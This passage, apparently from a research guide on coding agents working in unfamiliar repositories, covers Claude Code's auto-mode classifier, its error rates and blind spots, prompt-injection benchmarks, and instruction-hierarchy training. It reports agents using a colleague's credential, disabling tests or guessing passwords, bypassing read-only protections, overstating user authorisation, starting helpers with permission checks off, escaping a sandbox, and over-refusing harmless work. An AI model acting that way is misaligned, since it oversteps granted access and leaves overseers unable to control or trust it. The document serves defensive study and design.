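Other requests are honest but serve the project's interests more than the user's. Churchill (2026), in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*, describes two from well-known Linux projects, both meant to catch AI-written contributions that nobody has reviewed. In its AGENTS.md, NetworkManager tells agents to include a rare word in commit messages and other text for the project, and automated checks then search for it. In systemd, an agent that changes a source file must add a note to the top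 of the README, and a person is supposed to remove the note after reviewing the work.

An agent that follows NetworkManager's rule without telling the user labels their contribution as machine-written without their knowledge, while one that quietly ignores the rule helps the user get past a check that the project is entitled to make. The agent can avoid both problems by telling the user about the rule before submitting anything, so that the user can decide whether to contribute on the project's terms.

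If a user only wants the tests to pass in a local copy, NetworkManager's rule wouldn't apply, because the user isn't submitting anything. The systemd rule would, because it covers any change to a source file. But following it would leave an unexplained line in the user's README, so the agent would do better to leave that line out and mention the rule in its summary.

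## When to act, ask or decline

At each step of the first session, the agent can act, ask or decline. Acting means taking the step without consulting the user, and asking means describing the step and waiting for an answer. Declining means skipping the step and telling the user.

An agent can decline one step without refusing the whole task. If the library's README tells the agent to run an unknown set-up script, the agent can skip the script and still install the dependencies, run the tests and fix any failures that don't depend on it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to deploy a project using a tool that would also have overwritten a source file. An approval system blocked the command and told the agent why, so the agent completed the deployment by copying the files into place itself. Refusing the whole task makes sense only if the task itself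 is harmful or no useful part of it is safe.

### What the choice depends on

In published guidance, whether an agent should act, ask or decline depends mostly on whether the user can undo the step, whether the request covers it, who it could harm, and whether anyone is available to answer questions.

Anthropic says Claude Code can edit project files without review in its automatic mode because the user can check those edits through version control. Running code is harder to judge because the user can undo some effects, such as a deleted file, but not others, such as a test sending a credential to a stranger. Wu and colleagues tested a system that shows the agent its file changes after each command so that it can reverse them. On one benchmark, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with this system, compared with 19.7% with no safeguard.

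Anthropic reads requests narrowly. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. Agents sometimes act on such questions anyway. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a second model continue real coding sessions as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Of the three models tested, Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest model. In another scenario, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's working credential was in a nearby file. Agents used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of sessions.

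A request may also require less work than it seems to. The library's tests may fail because of a problem on the user's machine, in which case the library's code needs no fix. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave agents code that was already correct, and they made unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the problem first, and to stop if it was gone, helped a lot, but it also led some agents to stop when an earlier fix was wrong and work remained.

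Users can accept a risk to their own machine, but not for their colleagues or the library's maintainers. Several of Anthropic's rules protect other people, for example by blocking changes to shared infrastructure.

**Whether anyone is there.** If nobody can answer, the agent has to decline any step that it would otherwise have asked about.

These considerations can conflict. Codex has a reviewing model that separately rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at 30 actions that the model had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk. The model approved 16, and its explanations nearly always mentioned that the action was reversible or small. Reversibility is a good reason to go ahead when a request is vague, but a poor one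 when the reviewer has already concluded that the user didn't ask for the action.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Coding agents offer approval modes from confirming every action to full autonomy, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a trend towards autonomy. Claude Code has six modes, according to Anthropic's documentation.

| Mode | What runs without a question |
|---|---|
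| Manual | Reading, and commands that only read |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands inside the project |
| Plan | Research; edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, most project edits, and whatever the classifier approves |
| Don't ask | Reading and anything the user approved in advance; the tool denies the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

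In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Recent versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in this mode unless a setting changes the default, so the user in the running example would probably be in it. A repository's own settings can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode, but they can select any other mode, including the one that accepts edits.

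When the agent proposes an action, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Claude Code applies the user's saved rules, which can allow, block or require a prompt for particular commands. It suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any shell command.
2. It approves reading, and edits inside the working directory. It makes an exception for some protected files, and it asks the user the first time the agent reads something outside the project.
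3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network requests.
4. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it looks again and reasons before deciding.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

A narrow saved rule such as "allow `npm test`" still applies in an unfamiliar repository, so if a user saved it for their own projects, the agent would run a stranger's tests without review. Claude Code has a setting that sends all shell commands to the classifier instead.

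The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls, so neither the agent nor a hostile file can persuade it to approve an action. When Anthropic tried including them, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. A separate check scans tool results for prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

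The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md as guidance, which leaves a gap in this protection. The documentation calls it "your CLAUDE.md content", but in a cloned repository a stranger may have written it. Anthropic ignores classifier rules in a project's settings files because a repository could otherwise grant itself permissions, and CLAUDE.md raises the same concern.

By default, the classifier blocks running code straight from a download, sending sensitive data elsewhere, changing where pushes go, and destroying files that existed before the session. The agent also may not delete a test that guards security behaviour or force it to pass, which is especially relevant when a user asks it to "get the tests passing". A few blocks, mainly those against sending out data, hold whatever the user says. The user can lift most others by specifically asking for the action.

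After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

### Three defaults that matter in a stranger's project

The classifier treats the working directory as trusted. Anthropic's original design listed running code cloned from external repositories among the things to block. But if the user clones the library and starts Claude Code inside it, the library becomes the trusted directory. The same code, with the same risk, would have counted as external if the agent had cloned it while working in another folder.

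The classifier also allows the agent to install any dependency that the project declares. This is sensible in the user's own project, where the user or a colleague chose the dependencies, but less so in a cloned library, where a stranger chose them. The poisoned axios versions would have counted as declared dependencies.

Auto mode makes the agent more likely to keep working than to stop and ask clarifying questions. The agent still asks if the user's prompt explicitly relies on it doing so, so a user who wants it to check before doing anything unusual in an unfamiliar repository should say that in the first message.

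### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic has published two sets of error rates, in March and August 2026.

| What Anthropic tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents (March) | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request (March) | Approved 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out (March) | Approved 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers (August) | Approved 11% |
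| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, after improvements (August) | Approved 7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to an ordinary session, but it rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

Anthropic reports that in a commissioned test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier accounts for little of this result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without it.

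Yang and colleagues got much worse results when they tested the classifiers in three products on routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the task's limits, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. The classifiers also blocked 10% to 37% of the legitimate actions. The test was made hard on purpose by leaving the limits out of the requests. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files.

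Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits. With that sentence, the classifiers approved 8–26% of those 132 actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents redid all the tasks with the added sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so a real user's would be less complete, but a user could add "change only this folder, and don't push" to the four-word request in a few seconds.

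Stating limits doesn't show the classifier what a command will do. Wu and colleagues note that `make clean` removes temporary files in one project and could delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. They tested approval systems on 102 tasks in which a project's tool could secretly damage a protected file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 71.6% with no approval. The agent and the classifier both ran on other companies' models, so the exact figures may not apply to Anthropic's product. But the weakness comes from the limited information the classifier receives. Wu and colleagues also tested their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the project and shows the effects to a reviewing model. When Caper replaced the classifier, harm fell to 6.9%.

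A classifier sometimes approves something the user would have refused, but this was rare in Anthropic's experiment. Testers blocked six dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

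These comparisons are with typical users. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. Such a user also has information that the classifier lacks, for example that the library came from a recruiter they have never met. They can keep auto mode on and add rules that require a prompt for the few commands they care about.

Cursor is more conservative by default and asks before each terminal command. Users can switch to its Auto-review classifier, but Cursor describes this and its other run modes as best-effort guardrails, not a hard security boundary. Its security documentation gives no error rates, so there is no good way to compare the two classifiers.

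### The running example, step by step

The table applies these considerations to five steps that might follow from "get the tests passing".

| Step | Can the user undo it? | Does the request cover it? | Auto mode's default | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's files | Nothing changes | Yes | Allows it | Act |
| Install declared dependencies | Yes, unless install scripts run | Yes | Allows it | Act, with scripts off |
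| Run the tests | Not if they send data out | Yes | The classifier decides, unless a saved rule allows it | Act, in a sandbox if possible |
| Run a download that an error message proposes | Often not | Unclear | Blocks it | Investigate, then ask |
| Push the fix | Not reliably | No | Allows it | Leave it to the user |

The agent can take the first three steps without asking. A question like "May I run the tests?" would only repeat what the user has already requested.

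Suppose four tests then fail with a message that a helper program is missing and a command to download and run it. As with a tool that AGENTS.md says to install, the agent can check the claim first, and it should ask before running anything from an unfamiliar address. The agent can also download the script and read it without running it, which auto mode normally allows.

Pushing is the one step where auto mode's default allows more than the user requested. Anthropic allows pushes to almost any branch of the current repository, including the main one. This seldom matters with a stranger's library, since the user usually doesn't have permission to push there. If the push fails, the classifier stops the agent from copying the project to a new online repository or pushing somewhere else, unless the user named the destination. But if the library belongs to the user's employer, an unrequested push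 could reach colleagues within minutes.

The user can prevent this by saying "don't push", which the classifier treats as a reason to block. That instruction may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a saved rule when the user needs a hard guarantee. The agent itself may also ignore a written prohibition. In Lim and Neo's tests, Kimi K3 sometimes got around a file's read-only protection even after CLAUDE.md had forbidden it, while the other two models stopped doing so entirely.

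### Asking a question the user can answer

Agents seldom ask questions unless told to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to remove most of the detail from 500 real software problems, then let agents question a simulated user who had the full description. Making them ask improved their results by up to 74% over working from the vague version alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, recovering 89% of the performance it had with full information.

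When the agents could choose whether to ask, most couldn't tell a vague task from a complete one. Even when strongly encouraged to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 18% of the vague tasks, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The simulated user was probably more patient than a real one, so the gains from asking may be smaller in practice.

More recent models have the same problem. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five essential facts from each of 300 tasks and gave the agents a tool for asking about them. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% with all the facts but only 9.4% when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. The benchmark also penalises pointless questions. Its score combines precision $P$, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall $R$, the share of missing facts that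 the agent obtained:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An agent that finds 80% of the missing facts by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores about 15%.

Separating the search for missing information from the coding seems to help. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a system that did this solved 69.4% of vague tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

Agents usually ask better questions after some exploration. In a test on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the missing facts when it could explore and 11% when it had only the task description. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 learned about as much from four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six, because it read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents misread or didn't read files they needed in 22% to 33% of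 code-writing cases, and far more often in some other kinds of work.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues criticise questions that are too general, such as whether any workarounds exist, and questions about implementation details that the user is unlikely to know. When asking about a risky step, the agent should specify the file, the action and the consequence. "Is it safe to continue?" includes none of these and leaves the user to do the agent's checking. A better question would be: "Four tests need a program that `scripts/setup.sh` downloads from an address that I can't confirm is related to this project. If I run it, it could read your files. Should I run it, or leave those tests failing?"

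Auto mode's classifier also requires approvals to be specific. The user's message has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't authorize a force-push unless it also names the branch. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so it may not be able to identify what a bare "yes" approves. The agent can ask the user to restate the action in the reply.

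Frequent questions may teach users to approve without reading, as permission prompts already do. This is a strong reason not to ask about routine steps, and a classifier that clears those steps leaves the user with fewer and more important questions. It is a weaker reason not to ask about the limits of a task, because one such question at the start could replace dozens of later prompts. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that the user's answer would improve every decision the classifier makes afterwards. Auto mode discourages clarifying questions, so it may prevent some of the most useful ones.

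Tools that stop to ask seem to keep agents closer to the request. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) found out-of-scope actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The tools differ in other ways too, so asking may not explain the whole gap.

### What to report

An agent that declines a step must also stop looking for ways around it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repair tasks with an obstacle that only a person could remove, such as source files the agent wasn't allowed to change. In 98.6% of runs the agent gathered enough evidence to know that it needed a person, but in about a third it kept going until it ran out of steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person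 cut the share of runs that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%.

The hand-off reports nearly always named the obstacle and the help needed. But 35.7% described the agent's own progress, and what it had checked, only in part. After a suspicious find, that information matters even more, because the user needs to know whether the code has already run. If the agent found a line in a test helper that sends files to an outside server, a useful report would include:

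- the file and line, and what the code appears to do;
- whether the code ran, and what it could have reached if so;
- what the agent did instead, and which tests it therefore couldn't check;
- what the user has to decide or do next, such as replacing a credential.

The agent's report should describe the suspicious code without accusing anyone of a crime, since the code might be clumsy error reporting. It also shouldn't include any live credential the agent found, because that would copy the secret elsewhere. Warning the maintainers on GitHub might be a good idea, but it means posting publicly in the user's name, so the agent should ask first.

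### Hard cases

By default, recent versions of Claude Code start unattended scripted runs in manual mode and deny any action that would need approval. If the script uses auto mode instead, no one is available to step in after repeated blocks. Anthropic's March design ended the run at that point, but according to the current documentation the agent keeps working without the blocked action. This prevents one false alarm from ending a long job, but it also removes a limit on an agent misled by injected text. The agent should treat each block as final, finish what it can and record what it left out.

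A user who says "just do it" in reply to the question about `setup.sh` knows what they are accepting, so the agent can run the script. A user who says it at the start probably means that they don't want questions about details. They can't have approved a download that neither they nor the agent knew about. Similarly, under Anthropic's rules, a specific request usually lifts a block, but a general one doesn't. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode with the instruction for an action in the user's own message, and auto mode allowed every action presented. The agent's own judgement therefore matters most when a user confidently asks for something that would harm other people.

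When a researcher asks the agent to analyse a repository they already believe is malicious, finding malicious code is no reason to refuse. Auto mode allows the agent to read and review security-related code as part of its task. The agent should run the code only if the researcher says so and has provided a disposable machine. Auto mode's defaults are poorly suited to this job because they treat the malware's folder as trusted and let the agent install whatever the repository's manifest declares. The researcher should tell the agent not to install or run anything, and should work on an isolated machine in case it does.

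## Training an agent to be cautious by default

Trust prompts, sandboxes and classifier review all limit an agent from the outside. Developers can also train the model itself to be careful, which would protect users who have changed no settings and read no documentation. To handle an unfamiliar repository well, a model would have to learn to:

- notice suspicious content, such as a set-up step that has nothing to do with the project;
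- withhold authority from that content;
- stop before running anything harmful, instead of warning the user afterwards;
- stay quiet when nothing is wrong.

The four behaviors are hard to learn together because a model can get one right while failing at another. It could avoid running anything harmful by treating every repository as an attack, or avoid raising false alarms by never speaking up.

Even noticing an attack is difficult, because hidden instructions aren't a reliable sign of one. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) measured hidden text addressed to AI systems on GitHub and found that projects mostly use it to direct their own agents. A model that reported every hidden instruction would mostly report honest maintainers.

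No public work appears to train a model specifically for opening an unfamiliar repository. The closest is training on an instruction hierarchy, which is also a defence against prompt injection.

### How instruction-hierarchy training works

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's input to set which one the model should follow when two conflict. OpenAI ranks system messages highest, then developer messages, user messages and finally tool messages, which contain the results of the model's actions. When a coding agent opens a README, the text normally arrives as a tool message, so it ranks lowest.

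Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the rule in terms of sets. Let $R_0$ be every response the model could give, and let $S_i$ be the responses that would satisfy source $i$, counting down from the highest rank. The responses still open to the model after source $i$ are:

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i, \text{ or } R_{i-1} \text{ if no response is in both sets}$$

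The model narrows its options one source of instructions at a time and skips any source that would leave it with none. Suppose the user says "get the tests passing, but don't edit the tests". If the README only gives the command for running the tests, the model can follow both. If the README tells agents to delete failing tests, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the README.

The formula is less help with the original request, "Get the tests passing", because that request rules out hardly anything. If a README contains an instruction to send the agent's logs to a server, the agent could follow both, so the formula, read literally, allows it to send them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced this kind of training, had a broader rule, under which a model also shouldn't follow lower-ranked instructions that are merely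 unrelated to its task. The original Model Spec's rule about tool outputs would also rule out sending the logs.

Guo and colleagues train a model to follow the ranking like this:

1. Before training, a language model writes simple tasks. Each has a high-ranking instruction, such as "Output must be valid JSON", a blank space for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys the high-ranking instruction.
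2. During training, a second model acts as the attacker and fills in the blank. It tries a message on the current version of the model in training, sees whether the message worked, and revises it until it stops or runs out of attempts.
3. The model in training answers the finished prompt several times.
4. The Python program scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely.
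5. The researchers mix in some ordinary work, such as writing and using tools, so that the model doesn't lose other skills.

The attacker model itself never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

The tasks are easy on purpose. If a model fails a hard task with conflicting instructions, the researchers can't tell whether it misjudged which instruction ranks higher or just couldn't do the task. A program gives the score because a language model acting as judge makes mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit.

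### Results since 2024

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. To teach it to follow compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, gave the pieces different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had seen the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training.

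Training a model to behave as though planted text weren't there suits a chatbot better than a coding agent, because the model won't tell the user about the text, and someone who has just cloned a poisoned library would want to know. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to ignore every instruction it met while browsing or using tools, a rule they described as something to refine later. A coding agent that followed that rule strictly would skip the legitimate set-up steps in a README.

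In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about how the system and user messages relate before answering. Their dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 examples, mostly rules about format, length or keywords that a program can check. They used Claude 4 Sonnet to rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system message. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, from 46% to 63% on the conflict tasks of a separate benchmark, IHEval. Training with random rewards gave no improvement there, so the gain came from rewarding correct answers and not just from extra practice.

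A developer could try explaining the ranking in the prompt instead of training the model to follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) says that this helped little in the original IHEval tests, and that models have trouble following a hierarchy reliably without extra training. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit depends on the model. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the largest they tested, a short prompt explaining the ranking raised the score from 71% to 91%, and training added less than two points.

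Guo and colleagues applied their method to GPT-5-Mini, and its average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also hired 127 people to attack the original and trained models. Those who succeeded at a given task shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one (about 52, compared with 33).

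Later work changed the kinds of conflict used in training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks instead of three or four and bases the training penalty on how serious a violation is. More ranks could be useful in a repository, where the user's notes and a stranger's README may both reach the model as tool messages.

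*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA included conflicts over constraints, meaning limits on how to do a task, but not conflicts between two whole tasks. An instruction in a README to run an installer, when the user only asked for a summary, is closer to a conflict between two tasks.

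To fill the gap, they wrote 9,544 small puzzles in which two messages each tell the model to transform the other. For example, the system message might say to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response follows the system's instruction and treats the user's as plain text. They divided the model's performance with a conflict by its performance without one. Training raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models, so the gains may be smaller against such attackers.

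### Keeping the model from refusing harmless requests

A model can score well on tests with conflicting instructions by learning a shortcut, such as refusing whenever it sees the word "password". Wallace and colleagues noticed this problem in 2024. Their model followed harmless instructions nearly as well as before on most tests, but did worse on ordinary questions about its system message and on harmless requests that looked like attacks.

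The usual remedy for excessive caution is to train on harmless examples as well. Zheng and colleagues left half of their examples without a conflict. Guo and colleagues went further and had an attacker model rewrite innocent requests to seem forbidden. The model in training loses the reward if it refuses them. In one task, the system message gives a password and says that it isn't confidential, so the model should reveal it when asked.

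Guo and colleagues also trained a version without the look-alikes, which shows how much they matter:

| Average score | With look-alikes | Without look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting conflicting instructions | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Avoiding needless refusals | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Helpfulness in safety tests | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Judged only on resistance, the version without look-alikes was slightly better. In practice it would have been much more annoying to use.

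The version with look-alikes also had drawbacks. Its win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for how much users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists both results under the heading "No capability regressions", even though it also calls them slight regressions.

Chen and colleagues trained their models only on examples with conflicts. Average performance on ordinary tasks barely changed, but in a few cases a model did a task better when someone was trying to interfere than when nobody was. They take this as a sign of excessive defensiveness and say future training needs to include examples without conflicts.

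All these harmless examples come from chat. None resembles a legitimate README that requires a tool from the company's own server, a case where a cautious coding agent could easily raise a false alarm.

Anthropic's models show the same trade-off in coding. Anthropic reports that in tests of Claude Code on cybersecurity requests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. These tests cover what users ask for, not what a repository contains, but a model that is too cautious with users' requests is probably also cautious with unfamiliar files.

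### Prompt injection results for coding agents

OpenAI has published its training method in some detail, but Anthropic's public account is more general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks, says that fine-tuning aims to match Claude's behaviour to its constitution. It doesn't explain how, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the models' resistance to injected text comes from training on such text.

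The results are better documented, at least for Anthropic's models. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the model's February 2026 system card. Digital Applied (2026) reported the figures for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives those for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
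| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical desktop, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical desktop, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security company Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
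| Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The desktop results show that an attack that usually fails on a single attempt may well succeed if the attacker can keep trying. Someone who plants text in a popular repository gets a new attempt every time an agent opens it. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%.

Coding looks much safer than desktop use, but the rows don't form a trend. Opus 4.8 scored worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting attacks in code, probably because its test was harder. Fable 5 scored better than Opus 4.8 on the same test, but Anthropic described the two models' overall vulnerability to attacks on agents as broadly comparable.

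Fable 5.1, released in September, did better than any earlier Claude model on an external prompt injection benchmark. However, Anthropic found that its underlying model was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. This could be a weakness in a repository, where a stranger can write that the user has already approved a step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current versions in November.

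These are all tests of injected text, so they don't cover poisoned dependencies or malicious tests.

### How much carries over to a repository

Most published instruction-hierarchy training uses chat messages and short text puzzles, so its value for a coding agent depends on how well the trained behavior transfers to work in a repository.

| Training | Models | Training material | Test closest to a repository |
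|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 hierarchy | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chat and web browsing | Instructions planted in tool results |
| VerIH (2025) | Qwen3, Qwen3.6, Phi-4-mini | Chat with rules about format and wording | Attempts to hijack a chatbot |
| IH-Challenge (2026) | GPT-5-Mini | Rules about format, banned words and secrets | Instructions planted in tool results |
| Conflicts between whole tasks (2026) | Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-12B | Pairs of text-processing instructions | A simulated repository whose README asks the agent to run an installer |

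There is good evidence that some of the caution an agent learns in training transfers to different tasks. After GPT-5-Mini was trained on tasks such as writing valid JSON and keeping a PIN secret, its score on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test rose from 44% to 100%. That test includes attacks meant to make an agent send malicious emails, which is very different from anything in the training tasks. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, its score rose only from 88% to 91%. The internal test used a fixed set of attacks, so a perfect score doesn't mean that new ones would fail.

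A harmful instruction in a README can be harder to spot than the conflicts in most of these tests, because it can look like an ordinary set-up step, as in the experiments by Kao and colleagues. A model that has learned to resolve obvious conflicts may not notice this kind. To recognise one, it has to work out what the step would do, for example that a "configuration check" sends a private file to an outsider.

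The rewards also leave out two things a coding agent needs to learn. In IH-Challenge, the program checks whether the answer obeys the high-ranking instruction, so a model that silently ignores an attack scores as well as one that reports it. The program also scores a written answer rather than the order of events in a session, so it might miss the late warnings that Zhu and colleagues observed.

### Training a model to ask

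The most relevant example for an unfamiliar repository comes from Chen and colleagues. The user asked for an analysis of a repository whose README contained an instruction for the agent to run an installation command. The original Qwen3.5-9B tried to run the installer, and only the simulated tool stopped it. After training, the model summarised the repository and asked the user before running anything.

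Nothing in the training data was about repositories, installers or asking permission. The model had only practised treating lower-ranked instructions as text to work on, and it apparently applied that habit to the README. But the researchers selected this one case, so it doesn't show how often the trained model would ask. The right answer was also fairly clear, because the user had asked only for an analysis. In the running example, the user wants the tests to pass, so the job may require installing something.

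Rewarding questions carelessly could produce a model that asks about everything, so a useful measure also has to penalise pointless questions, as the Ask-F1 score from Trinh and colleagues does. Needless questions are already a problem in practice. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section, "Keep caution from piling up", for developers whose agents ask for unnecessary approvals or hold back routine work. Some of its advice involves removing lines from the system prompt or from the notes and rules that agents carry. A developer who adds another warning after each incident may therefore make a well-trained model worse.

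A model avoids destructive actions partly by respecting limits that the user has already set. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. This result is for the finished model, so it doesn't show which part of the training helped.

### Trained judgement or fixed limits

The case for trained judgement is that nobody can write a rule for every repository. A harness can block all downloads or allow all of them, but it can't easily distinguish a tool the tests need from one a README mentions for no good reason. A model can read the tests to see which tools they need. Training can also prepare a model for attacks its developers didn't foresee, as Wallace and colleagues found with types of attack they had left out of the training.

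Trained models may also gain less from added safeguards. Guo and colleagues tried several, such as repeating the high-ranking instruction or having a second model rewrite the answer. Some of these made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. The trained version lost more capability, and some safeguards also made it less robust.

Supporters of fixed limits answer that a low failure rate isn't a guarantee. Willison (2026) accepts that training against prompt injection seems to make attacks much harder, but advises against relying on it where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. Willison was commenting on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. If all attacks resembled those attempts, the success rate would be below about 0.05%, but a real attacker can try something different. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against their improved model, the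 attacker's success rate climbed steadily. Adding a monitor to check the model's answers slowed this adaptive attacker, even though the same kind of monitor did little against fixed attacks.

Hierarchy training also relies on the harness to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once a harness gives text a high-ranking label, the model's training makes that text more influential. If a harness loads a stranger's AGENTS.md as though it came from the user or the developer, a well-trained model may obey it more faithfully than a poorly trained one. The model can still judge whether the contents make sense, but its training then works against the user.

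A capable model may get around fixed limits. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. A sandbox is therefore more dependable if the model inside it has learned not to look for a way out.

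The disagreement is mostly about which protection to rely on when a mistake would be irreversible. Wallace and colleagues described trained resistance as complementary to limits such as asking users to approve actions, and Guo and colleagues' experiment with paid attackers supports using both. Training cut the attackers' success rate from 36.2% to 11.7%, and adding a monitor cut it to 7.1%. Even a much lower rate would be a poor reason to run the small library's tests with the user's private keys accessible.

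## Measuring caution and usefulness together

Many security tests of coding agents focus on the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the planted harmful action took place. An agent can get a perfect score of 0% by doing nothing. If it refuses to open the small library's folder, no planted code will run, but the library's tests will still fail.

Researchers therefore combine attack success with other rates. An agent also has an easy way to score well on most of these, so none is much use alone.

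| Rate | What it counts | An easy way to score well |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Runs in which the planted harmful action took place | Do nothing |
| Alert rate | Runs in which the agent explicitly flagged the planted content | Warn about everything, or warn after the harm |
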